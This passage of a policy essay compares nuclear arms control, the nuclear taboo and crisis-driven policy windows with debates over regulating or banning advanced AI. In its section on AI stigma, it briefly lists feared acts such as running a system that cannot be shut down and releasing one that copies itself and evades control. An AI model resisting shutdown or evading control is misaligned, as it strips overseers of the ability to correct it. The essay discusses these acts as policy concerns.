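It considers a maximum build-up highly unlikely, partly because planners want to keep some missiles loaded with few warheads for smaller strikes. Some analysts want a larger force. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* recommends about 2,400 deployed American warheads, 55% more than the treaty allowed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that France and Britain have also decided to enlarge their arsenals, and attributes those decisions and a similar American one to worries about Russia.

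#### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that members had failed to agree on a document for the third time in a row.

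The main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had already deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Even a successful conference would therefore have placed few demands on the two largest nuclear powers.

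#### How each camp explains the failures

Arms controllers mostly blame particular decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, faults Trump for talking about "denuclearization" without a plan, and says a build-up is possible but "by no means inevitable". He wants Congress and allied governments to press for new talks. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) draws the procedural lesson that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that countries could monitor one another's launchers by satellite, since inspectors are unlikely to return soon.

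Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) said that most countries were working for disarmament in good faith while a "small handful" of nuclear-armed states and some allies undermined the NPT. The campaign had already helped bring about the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In *Time for a course correction?*, Ramana finds no realistic proposals for arms control or disarmament and concludes that only social movements can help, though he concedes that rallies for disarmament now tend to draw only dozens of people.

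The events of 2026 fit the abolitionists' prediction that limits would not last. They give less support to the abolitionists' strategy, because nothing suggests that governments unwilling to keep a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads would have accepted zero. The two camps had found some common ground even before New START expired. The Arms Control Association helped circulate a new "Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race", which asks for a mutual halt and also supports disarmament, according to Ploughshares.

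### The radical flank effect

A movement's radicals can help its moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in the 1980s, after finding that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights groups as Black militancy grew.

The best experimental evidence comes from Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had radical tactics, such as property destruction, or a radical agenda. Radical tactics, but not a radical agenda, raised support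 for the moderate group, which seemed less extreme by contrast.

However, *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six earlier experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme protest. A group that blocks roads may therefore lose support while increasing support for more moderate groups.

A British survey suggests that this can happen outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) questioned about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase tended to occur among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not rule out other causes.

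The experiments don't apply well to the nuclear dispute. Abolitionists differ from arms controllers mainly in their agenda, and differences in agenda had no effect in the experiments. Arms controllers also worry more about how officials will react than about how the public will, and an official who meets both groups may react differently from someone filling in an online survey.

### Prohibition and incremental regulation in AI

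AI safety advocates divide along similar lines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

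The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made a much more detailed proposal. Its 2026 draft agreement is based on the NPT. An earlier version by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The limit would apply to every country, including the United States and China, so it would avoid the NPT's division between states that may have the technology and states that may not.

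Other advocates work for outside audits, transparency laws and company commitments. They argue, as arms controllers do, that these measures reduce risk now and build expertise that governments will need for stronger rules. Prohibitionists answer that a published safety plan can make a dangerous project look responsible. Voluntary commitments have also proved easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and it no longer promises to pause when competitors are close behind.

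A ban on superintelligence is in one respect easier to accept than nuclear abolition, because nobody has superintelligence yet and no government would have to give up a weapon it already relied on. The non-nuclear members of the NPT similarly promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly all have kept that promise. But they could confirm that their neighbours had no bomb, while experts disagree about which AI systems would count as superintelligent and how close a given model is.

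New START is a warning to incrementalists about the concessions they make to win an agreement. If the AI industry accepts a federal transparency law only in return for a ban on stricter state laws, or for public money to build data centres, the concession may outlast the benefit. Advocates could ask for the concession to expire when the safety rules do, a condition that New START's supporters did not obtain.

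#### Have the two wings helped each other?

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, but none did. By the end of that year, the leading American companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Biden had signed his executive order on AI and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The letter may have made these measures seem moderate, but ChatGPT had appeared only four months before it and would have drawn attention to the subject anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

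California's experience suggests that moderation can help advocates pass a law, though a weaker one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to undergo annual audits and to be able to shut their models down. Some activists concluded that the industry would fight any serious measure, so advocates might as well ask for a pause. But supporters returned with a narrower bill that left out much of what had made the first one strong, including the audits, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. There is little sign that calls for a prohibition affected the outcome.

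There is some evidence of harm to moderates, though opponents of regulation might have attacked them anyway. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic builds frontier models and has never supported a ban on them. If critics treat such a company as alarmist, moderates may gain little protection by distancing themselves from prohibitionists.

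By late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for powers to halt development or for limits on superintelligence. Prohibitionists can claim to have made such requests easier to voice, much as the four elder statesmen made it easier for Obama to call for a world without nuclear weapons. But a year of serious incidents with AI agents explains the change at least as well.

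## The nuclear taboo and the use of stigma

Neither abolitionists nor arms controllers have eliminated nuclear weapons, but no government has used one in war since August 1945. Deterrence is part of the reason. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral norm against using them is another part, and that antinuclear campaigners helped create it. If she is right, the campaigns had an effect that counts of treaties and warheads do not measure. Campaigners have since tried to extend the norm to owning nuclear weapons, and some people who fear advanced AI would like a similar norm against building it.

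### What Tannenwald claims

The nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not merely unwise. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) starts from cases that deterrence does not explain well. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, though it had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them, as Argentina did in 1982, perhaps because they expected that the weapons would not be used.

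She describes several ways the taboo affects leaders. Some see nothing wrong with nuclear weapons but hold back because allies and voters would be outraged. Others think using them is simply wrong. The taboo also changes how officials classify weapons, so that a small nuclear bomb seems worse than a conventional attack that kills more people. Eventually an official may have to justify even raising the subject of nuclear use.

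Tannenwald searches secret documents and memoirs for signs that the nuclear taboo affected decisions, and compares what officials said in different wars. She does not claim that the taboo explains most of the record of nuclear non-use.

### How the stigma grew

In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of the bombing that had already destroyed Tokyo and Dresden. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how the atomic bomb came to seem different.

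Diplomats classed the atomic bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, alongside poison gas, which armies had largely left unused in the Second World War. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush drafted a statement for the American, British and Canadian governments that referred to weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", though he was thinking mainly of biological weapons. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects. General Groves had tried to prevent the comparison with poison gas by playing down reports of radiation sickness.

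Truman's own reaction also mattered. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later kept the bombs in civilian custody. Eisenhower was less cautious, and gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*

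Stigma was useful to the Soviet Union, which had fewer bombs than the United States and repeatedly proposed banning their use. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched the Stockholm petition against nuclear weapons, and organizers reported 500 million signatures. The campaign against fallout then spread the stigma among people with no sympathy for Moscow. Each war that ended without a nuclear attack made any future nuclear attack look like a larger break with custom.

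The American government resisted all this. Tannenwald uses that resistance to argue against the view that powerful states create international norms to suit themselves.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War

American commanders had military reasons not to use atomic bombs in Korea. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. But officials also worried about opinion abroad. That November a State Department officer called the bomb "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning" and warned that using it would lose the country more support than conventional bombing with the same results. When Truman let reporters think he was considering it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

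The best evidence that the taboo constrained leaders comes from 1953, when Eisenhower and Dulles, his secretary of state, wanted to treat atomic weapons like any others. At a meeting on 31 March they agreed that the "tabu" on the weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Both men resented the taboo, so we can believe them when they describe it as a constraint. Their remarks are weaker evidence that it would have stopped them from using the weapons. In May the National Security Council approved a plan to use atomic weapons against China if the peace talks failed. China accepted terms within weeks, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

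During the Vietnam War the United States had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, such as ports, bridges and railways. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described to State Department planners a weapon that would use a nuclear explosion above the battlefield to drive metal projectiles at the enemy, with only conventional effects on the ground. The planners unanimously opposed it. They still objected when he described a weapon whose nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen concluded that they rejected the act of setting off a nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects. This is good evidence for a taboo, since a purely military calculation would have depended on the damage.

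In 1969 President Nixon's staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war that October. Nixon later said he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered it in a concrete crisis. If Nixon's account is right, protesters demanding an end to the war also helped prevent a nuclear attack that most of them did not know was being considered.

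Tannenwald argues that by 1991 officials took the taboo for granted. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons, but President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." The administration still hinted publicly that it might use nuclear weapons.

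The Gulf War also shows a drawback of the taboo. American forces dropped an average of 5,800 tons of bombs a day and destroyed power and water systems, and many Iraqi civilians later died of disease. Officials said they could match the destruction of small nuclear weapons without the moral objections. Tannenwald suggests that shame attached to one weapon can make others seem acceptable by comparison.

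### Deterrence, usefulness and tradition

Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, at least after the late 1950s, when each could retaliate. It also had some influence in Vietnam, where U.S. officials feared that nuclear attacks would draw China, and eventually the Soviet Union, into the war.

Elsewhere, nuclear weapons may not have been very useful. In 1990 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that they should not even think about using them. Cheney wanted a study anyway. According to Powell's memoir, the study found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division in the desert, which left Powell with no doubt that they were impractical.

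Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the taboo had led it to develop them. That is plausible for the 1960s, when Kennedy wanted alternatives to massive retaliation. But if she credits the taboo both when leaders hold back and when they have no need of nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine evidence against her argument.

The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use" to "taboo". He argues that leaders hold back mainly because using nuclear weapons would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Leaders have kept planning for nuclear war and threatening it, which people do not normally do with something truly taboo. *Containing the Atom* applies the idea to the American strategist Paul Nitze, who accepted nuclear threats but wanted a very high barrier to use. A tradition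 raises that barrier, but leaders can still decide to cross it.

If Paul is right, a government convinced it could use one nuclear weapon without serious consequences would have little reason to refrain. Tannenwald would expect at least some leaders to refuse even then.

### What survey experiments found

Americans' approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Researchers wanted to know whether people would object as strongly to a nuclear attack that helped their own side.

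In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The story said that a nuclear strike and a conventional one would kill about the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Most opponents of the nuclear strike worried about setting a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies, which fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

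A second experiment recreated the choice of 1945 as a war with Iran. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, told participants that Iran had sunk an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. An American invasion had then stalled. The president could press on to Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Participants read different estimates of the civilian deaths:

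| Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 56% | about 59% |
| 2 million | about 48% | about 59% |

A death toll 20 times higher lowered the preference for the strike by only eight points and did not lower approval. About 11% of the second group preferred the invasion or were unsure, but would still have approved of the strike afterwards. Sagan concluded that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", according to Stanford News (2017).

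Americans are not unusual in supporting nuclear strikes. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found considerable support in all four countries. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) compares the reasons behind taboos on different weapons.

These experiments make it hard to believe that most people regard nuclear use as unthinkable. Sagan and Valentino also concluded that public opinion was unlikely to be a serious constraint on a president in wartime, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. But participants were judging short fictional scenarios, which Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object leave out real political stakes and context. In a real crisis, people would hear allies, generals and opposition politicians argue about the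 decision. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Americans' answers shift with the arguments they encounter in the press.

The surveys also don't measure what leaders believe. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011) points out that almost nobody in either American party was seriously proposing a nuclear attack on Iran, whatever the public might tolerate. A president may also overestimate how angry the public would be and hold back as a result.

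Wargames provide some evidence about people closer to power. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of the records of 26 political-military games played by American officials and experts found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They had mixed reasons, including ethics, reputation and doubts about military value. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes the survey research for sorting every motive into "rationalist" or "normative". These games support that criticism, since the same player can think a nuclear attack both wrong and foolish.

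### Russia's threats since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen, and put his nuclear forces on higher alert. That September, with his army retreating, he said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and was not bluffing. American officials took the danger seriously that autumn. In 2024 Russia revised its published doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

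Russia has used no nuclear weapons against Ukraine, although Ukraine has none of its own and no formal ally obliged to retaliate. The US government privately warned of catastrophic consequences, and a small nuclear weapon might have achieved little against dispersed troops. President Xi and Prime Minister Modi, whose countries were buying Russian oil, also spoke out against nuclear threats or use. Their objections are close to what Tannenwald calls an instrumental taboo, since Putin had to consider losing their support even if he had no moral qualms. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say how much weight he gave their objections.

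The threats had some success. Western governments delayed sending certain weapons to Ukraine partly because they feared escalation. The taboo therefore did not prevent a leader from benefiting from nuclear threats.

### ICAN and the 2017 treaty

The abolitionist campaign ICAN, founded in 2007, set out to stigmatize nuclear weapons. Its members and sympathetic governments thought arms control talks had failed because the nuclear powers controlled them. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, hospitals and food supplies. Small states could speak on those subjects with as much authority as the nuclear powers.

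The next step was to prohibit nuclear weapons without waiting for the states that had them. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans developing, testing, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and stationing them on a member's territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It took effect in January 2021.

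The treaty is gaining parties more slowly than before. It had 65 in June 2022, according to CanIndia News' *Inaugural meeting of UN nuclear weapon ban treaty opens in Vienna* (2022), and 73 by February 2025. It now has 75, well short of the number of countries that voted for it. Another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke, ICAN's head, argued that the treaty had influenced them anyway, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law for test victims, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. These measures may help people who have waited decades, but they do not affect either country's arsenal. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads,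 and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News.

ICAN also tries to make nuclear weapons an embarrassing investment. The Nation's *Rebuilding the Antinuclear Movement* describes ICAN's Don't Bank on the Bomb project, which publishes the names of institutions that finance nuclear weapons companies, and local campaigns to move public money elsewhere. In January 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its holdings in such companies, citing changes in society. The stigma influenced ABP but probably had little effect on the companies, because governments pay for nuclear weapons under long contracts and other investors can buy the shares.

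#### The landmine comparison

ICAN borrowed much of its approach from the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which also emphasized injuries, worked with middle-sized governments and bypassed reluctant great powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning the mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but exports almost stopped, members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and for long periods even the United States largely avoided using them.

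Armies could give up landmines fairly easily because they had other ways to slow an attacker, but nuclear-armed governments think they have no substitute for nuclear deterrence. The stigma against landmines was strongest in countries that did not expect to need them, and the ban weakened once members felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26.

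### Sweden's abandoned bomb

Sweden is one of the few countries that could probably have built nuclear weapons and decided not to. It began research in 1945, and by the late 1950s it had much of the necessary expertise. Military leaders wanted tactical weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, and many leading members of the governing Social Democratic Party agreed.

The women's federation of Sweden's Social Democratic Party came out against a Swedish bomb in 1956, and a national protest group followed two years later. Prime Minister Tage Erlander avoided splitting the party by postponing the decision. He allowed research described as protection against nuclear attack, some of which also kept open the option of building a weapon. During the delay, the public went from fairly evenly divided to clearly opposed. Sweden gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

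Sweden also had reasons besides stigma not to build the bomb. It would have taken money from conventional forces and the welfare state, and a small arsenal might have drawn an attack without deterring one. Although Sweden was officially neutral, its leaders also had reason to expect American help in a war. The 2023 comparison of protest movements that assessed the Freeze estimated the effect of protest on Sweden's decision at only 1–15 percentage points. That range is a guess, but it reflects how many other reasons Sweden had.

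The Swedish protesters probably mattered most in the 1950s, when they made it politically difficult for the government to decide quickly to build a bomb. By the time the costs were clearer and the superpowers were negotiating a treaty, Sweden had no bomb to give up. This suggests that stigma can help stop a state from building a weapon, at least while the government is undecided and can manage without one.

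### What the forbidden act would be for AI

A taboo needs an act that people can recognize. A nuclear explosion in war is sudden and unmistakable, but AI developers improve their models in many steps, and each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Building superintelligence is the obvious act to stigmatize, because it is what many campaigners fear most. But experts disagree about what would count as superintelligence, so a company could honestly deny that it had built it. By the time everyone agreed, it might be too late for shame to help. A government can keep a warhead in storage for decades, but a superintelligent system that its developers could not control might be dangerous as soon as they ran it. A norm like the nuclear taboo, which allowed governments to build tens of thousands of weapons as long as they did not use them, would therefore be inadequate. Sweden,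 which chose not to build the bomb, is the better precedent, though few governments or companies think they could do without advanced AI as easily as Sweden did without nuclear weapons.

Campaigners could instead stigmatize the attempt to build superintelligence. Some companies openly say this is their goal, so nobody would need to prove that they had succeeded. The companies could respond by describing the goal differently while doing the same research. Campaigners would then need inside evidence, perhaps from employees.

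A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to measure, but few people feel horror at a number. Other acts are easier to condemn:

- letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons
- knowingly running a system that its operators cannot shut down
- deliberately releasing a system that copies itself and evades control

A taboo on the first act already has diplomatic support. The parties to the 2017 treaty called on nuclear states this December to keep human control as AI enters their command and warning systems, WPXI reports. But such a taboo would cover only a small part of the danger from AI, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. The other two acts are closer to what safety advocates fear, but shame works best against deliberate acts, and a company might do either of these by accident.

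Diplomats could prepare the category in advance, as they did in 1948 when they defined weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons. Those diplomats were able to compare future weapons with bombs that had already destroyed two cities. AI has no such example, so campaigners would be asking people to feel revulsion at something nobody has seen. The habit of restraint that strengthened the nuclear taboo would also form slowly, because a company can't show restraint by not building superintelligence until it is able to build it.

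#### What stigma would cost

Few voters ever bought anything from a missile programme, but many use an AI company's products every day. If a campaign calls the whole company shameful, those people can either feel guilty or ignore the campaign, and most will probably find it easier to ignore. Boeing is a discouraging precedent, since ICAN's criticism of its nuclear weapons work has not led travellers to avoid its airliners. However, customers can cancel a subscription, which gives them some direct influence that opponents of missiles lacked.

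Stigma could also drive out the employees who care most about safety, since they are likely to be the most sensitive to it. As an invented example, suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers care strongly about safety. If shame leads 15 of them and five of the other 70 to quit, their share of the research staff falls from 30% to about 19%. Stigma might also lead executives who now admit publicly that their systems could be catastrophic to say less, and companies might report fewer accidents.

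Campaigners can reduce these drawbacks by condemning a particular act instead of everyone who works on AI. But they would then face the problem that arose in the Gulf War. If people see one kind of system as unacceptable, a company can present a slightly less capable one as responsible, even if it is also dangerous.

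## Crises and accidents as openings for policy

A norm like the nuclear taboo takes decades to form, but a crisis can change policy much faster. Many people who work on AI safety expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to make them act but small enough to survive. Governments responded to some nuclear scares with treaties and to others with more weapons, and hid several from the public.

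### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run through government largely independently. The first is problems that officials think they should address. The second is proposals, which specialists may refine for years before anyone powerful wants them. The third is politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. According to *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), when the three meet, officials have a brief policy window in which they can adopt a proposal that they could not have adopted before.

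A focusing event can open such a window. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. The event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm must threaten an identifiable place or group, and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time as policymakers. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

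A shock draws attention to a problem, but Kingdon's model implies that little will follow without a ready proposal and an official willing to adopt it. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which get enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because each side promotes its own account of the cause. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

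The model is easy to fit to events afterwards, because somebody has nearly always drafted a relevant proposal before the shock. A useful test has to include shocks that produced no policy change and shocks that helped the movement's opponents.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the superpowers were closer to nuclear war than ever before. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

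Several agreements followed within a year. Diplomats had proposed all of them before the crisis:

| | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Soviet proposal for better communication between leaders, July 1962 | Agreement signed 20 June 1963 |
| Limited test ban | British-American draft, August 1962 | Treaty signed 5 August 1963 |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Part of both superpowers' disarmament drafts of 1962 | UN resolution, 17 October 1963 |
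| Latin America without nuclear weapons | Brazil raised the idea at the UN in September 1962 | Five presidents endorsed it in April 1963; treaty signed in 1967 |

The idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban missile crisis. KAS's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the preliminary discussions to 1954, and according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, a magazine editor named Jess Gorkin badgered the presidential candidates about it in 1960. The Soviet Union proposed a link in July 1962, but as part of a plan for general disarmament that it would not split up, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During the crisis that October, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The United States proposed a direct link in December, and the Soviet Union accepted it as a separate measure in April 1963. Kennedy (1963) called the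 agreement "a limited but practical step forward". The two governments chose a teleprinter instead of a telephone to give leaders time to think and to reduce translation errors.

The test ban had been further along. On 27 August 1962 Britain and the United States presented two drafts in Geneva, one banning all tests and one exempting underground tests. The Soviet delegate attacked the second as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. Eleven months later, after 12 days of talks in Moscow, negotiators agreed on a ban that also exempted underground tests, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

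The Soviet government's willingness to accept the proposals had changed much more than the proposals themselves, as we would expect from Kingdon's model. The crisis probably contributed a good deal to that change, although Khrushchev's quarrel with China did too.

Soviet leaders also concluded that they had backed down because they had fewer missiles. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to about 1,500 a decade later, and the treaties of 1963 did nothing to stop this build-up. The crisis can't have caused all of it, because Soviet designers had already begun work on some of these missiles, but it gave the military a powerful argument for building more.

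### Petrov and Able Archer, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

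Petrov did not control any weapons, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. Still, a false report could have reached leaders who had only minutes to decide. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. If people had known about it at the time, it might have greatly affected the arms control debates of the 1980s.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that the exercise had alarmed Moscow. American intelligence documents declassified in 2021 describe Soviet aircraft in East Germany on alert with nuclear bombs.

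#### How dangerous was the exercise?

In 1990 a US intelligence review board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise. Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents in 2016, also thinks the danger was real. The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in a 2020 article based largely on Eastern European archives that Soviet intelligence knew the exercise was coming and understood what it was, and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

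The aircraft on alert do not prove that the Soviet military feared an attack, because it might have armed a few planes as a routine precaution. The best evidence would be records of the Soviet leadership's private discussions, but historians have seen few of them. Miles makes a good case that Moscow was not about to launch its missiles. But a second false alarm like Petrov's might have met less scepticism if it had come during the exercise.

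#### What Reagan learned

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. British and American intelligence reports on the scare reached him over the following months. In his memoirs he wrote that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

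The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the scare helped turn Reagan towards negotiation in January 1984. Its effect is hard to separate from those of *The Day After*, the Freeze and the coming election. Even if Miles is right that the Soviets were never close to war, the reports could have changed Reagan's mind if he believed them.

Able Archer does not meet Birkland's definition, since the public knew almost nothing about it. Kingdon's looser definition also included a policymaker's personal experience, which fits Reagan better. His change of mind had modest results at first. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had already been promoting joint centres to reduce the risk of accidental war, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up a version of them. Larger agreements were not possible until Moscow had a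 willing leader.

### Accidents the public did not hear about

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three of the eight crew members died. One bomb went through most of its arming steps and came down by parachute. Parker Jones, a weapons safety specialist, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

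Newspapers had covered the crash, but the air force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. Jones's memo stayed secret until 2013. Engineers at the weapons laboratories used accidents like this to argue for better safety devices, but the first bombs with a modern electrical safety system entered service only in 1977. Few people outside the government knew enough to demand one sooner.

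Two later crashes were impossible to hide because they happened in allied countries and scattered plutonium. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. Robert McNamara wanted to stop keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, but the military chiefs persuaded him to reduce the flights instead. Two years later, another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the Pentagon ended the flights almost immediately. By then, there was already a proposal to end them and an official willing to do it, and long-range missiles had made the flights less necessary.

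### Shocks that led to more weapons

In Kingdon's model, a crisis can open the way for an arms build-up as well as for restraint. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949, which had helped the supporters of the hydrogen bomb, also led Truman to order a review of national strategy. The resulting paper, NSC-68, recommended a huge military build-up in April 1950, but Truman hesitated because of the cost. After North Korea invaded the South that June, he approved the policy, and American military spending roughly tripled. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, had a proposal ready when the crisis came, as a policy entrepreneur should.

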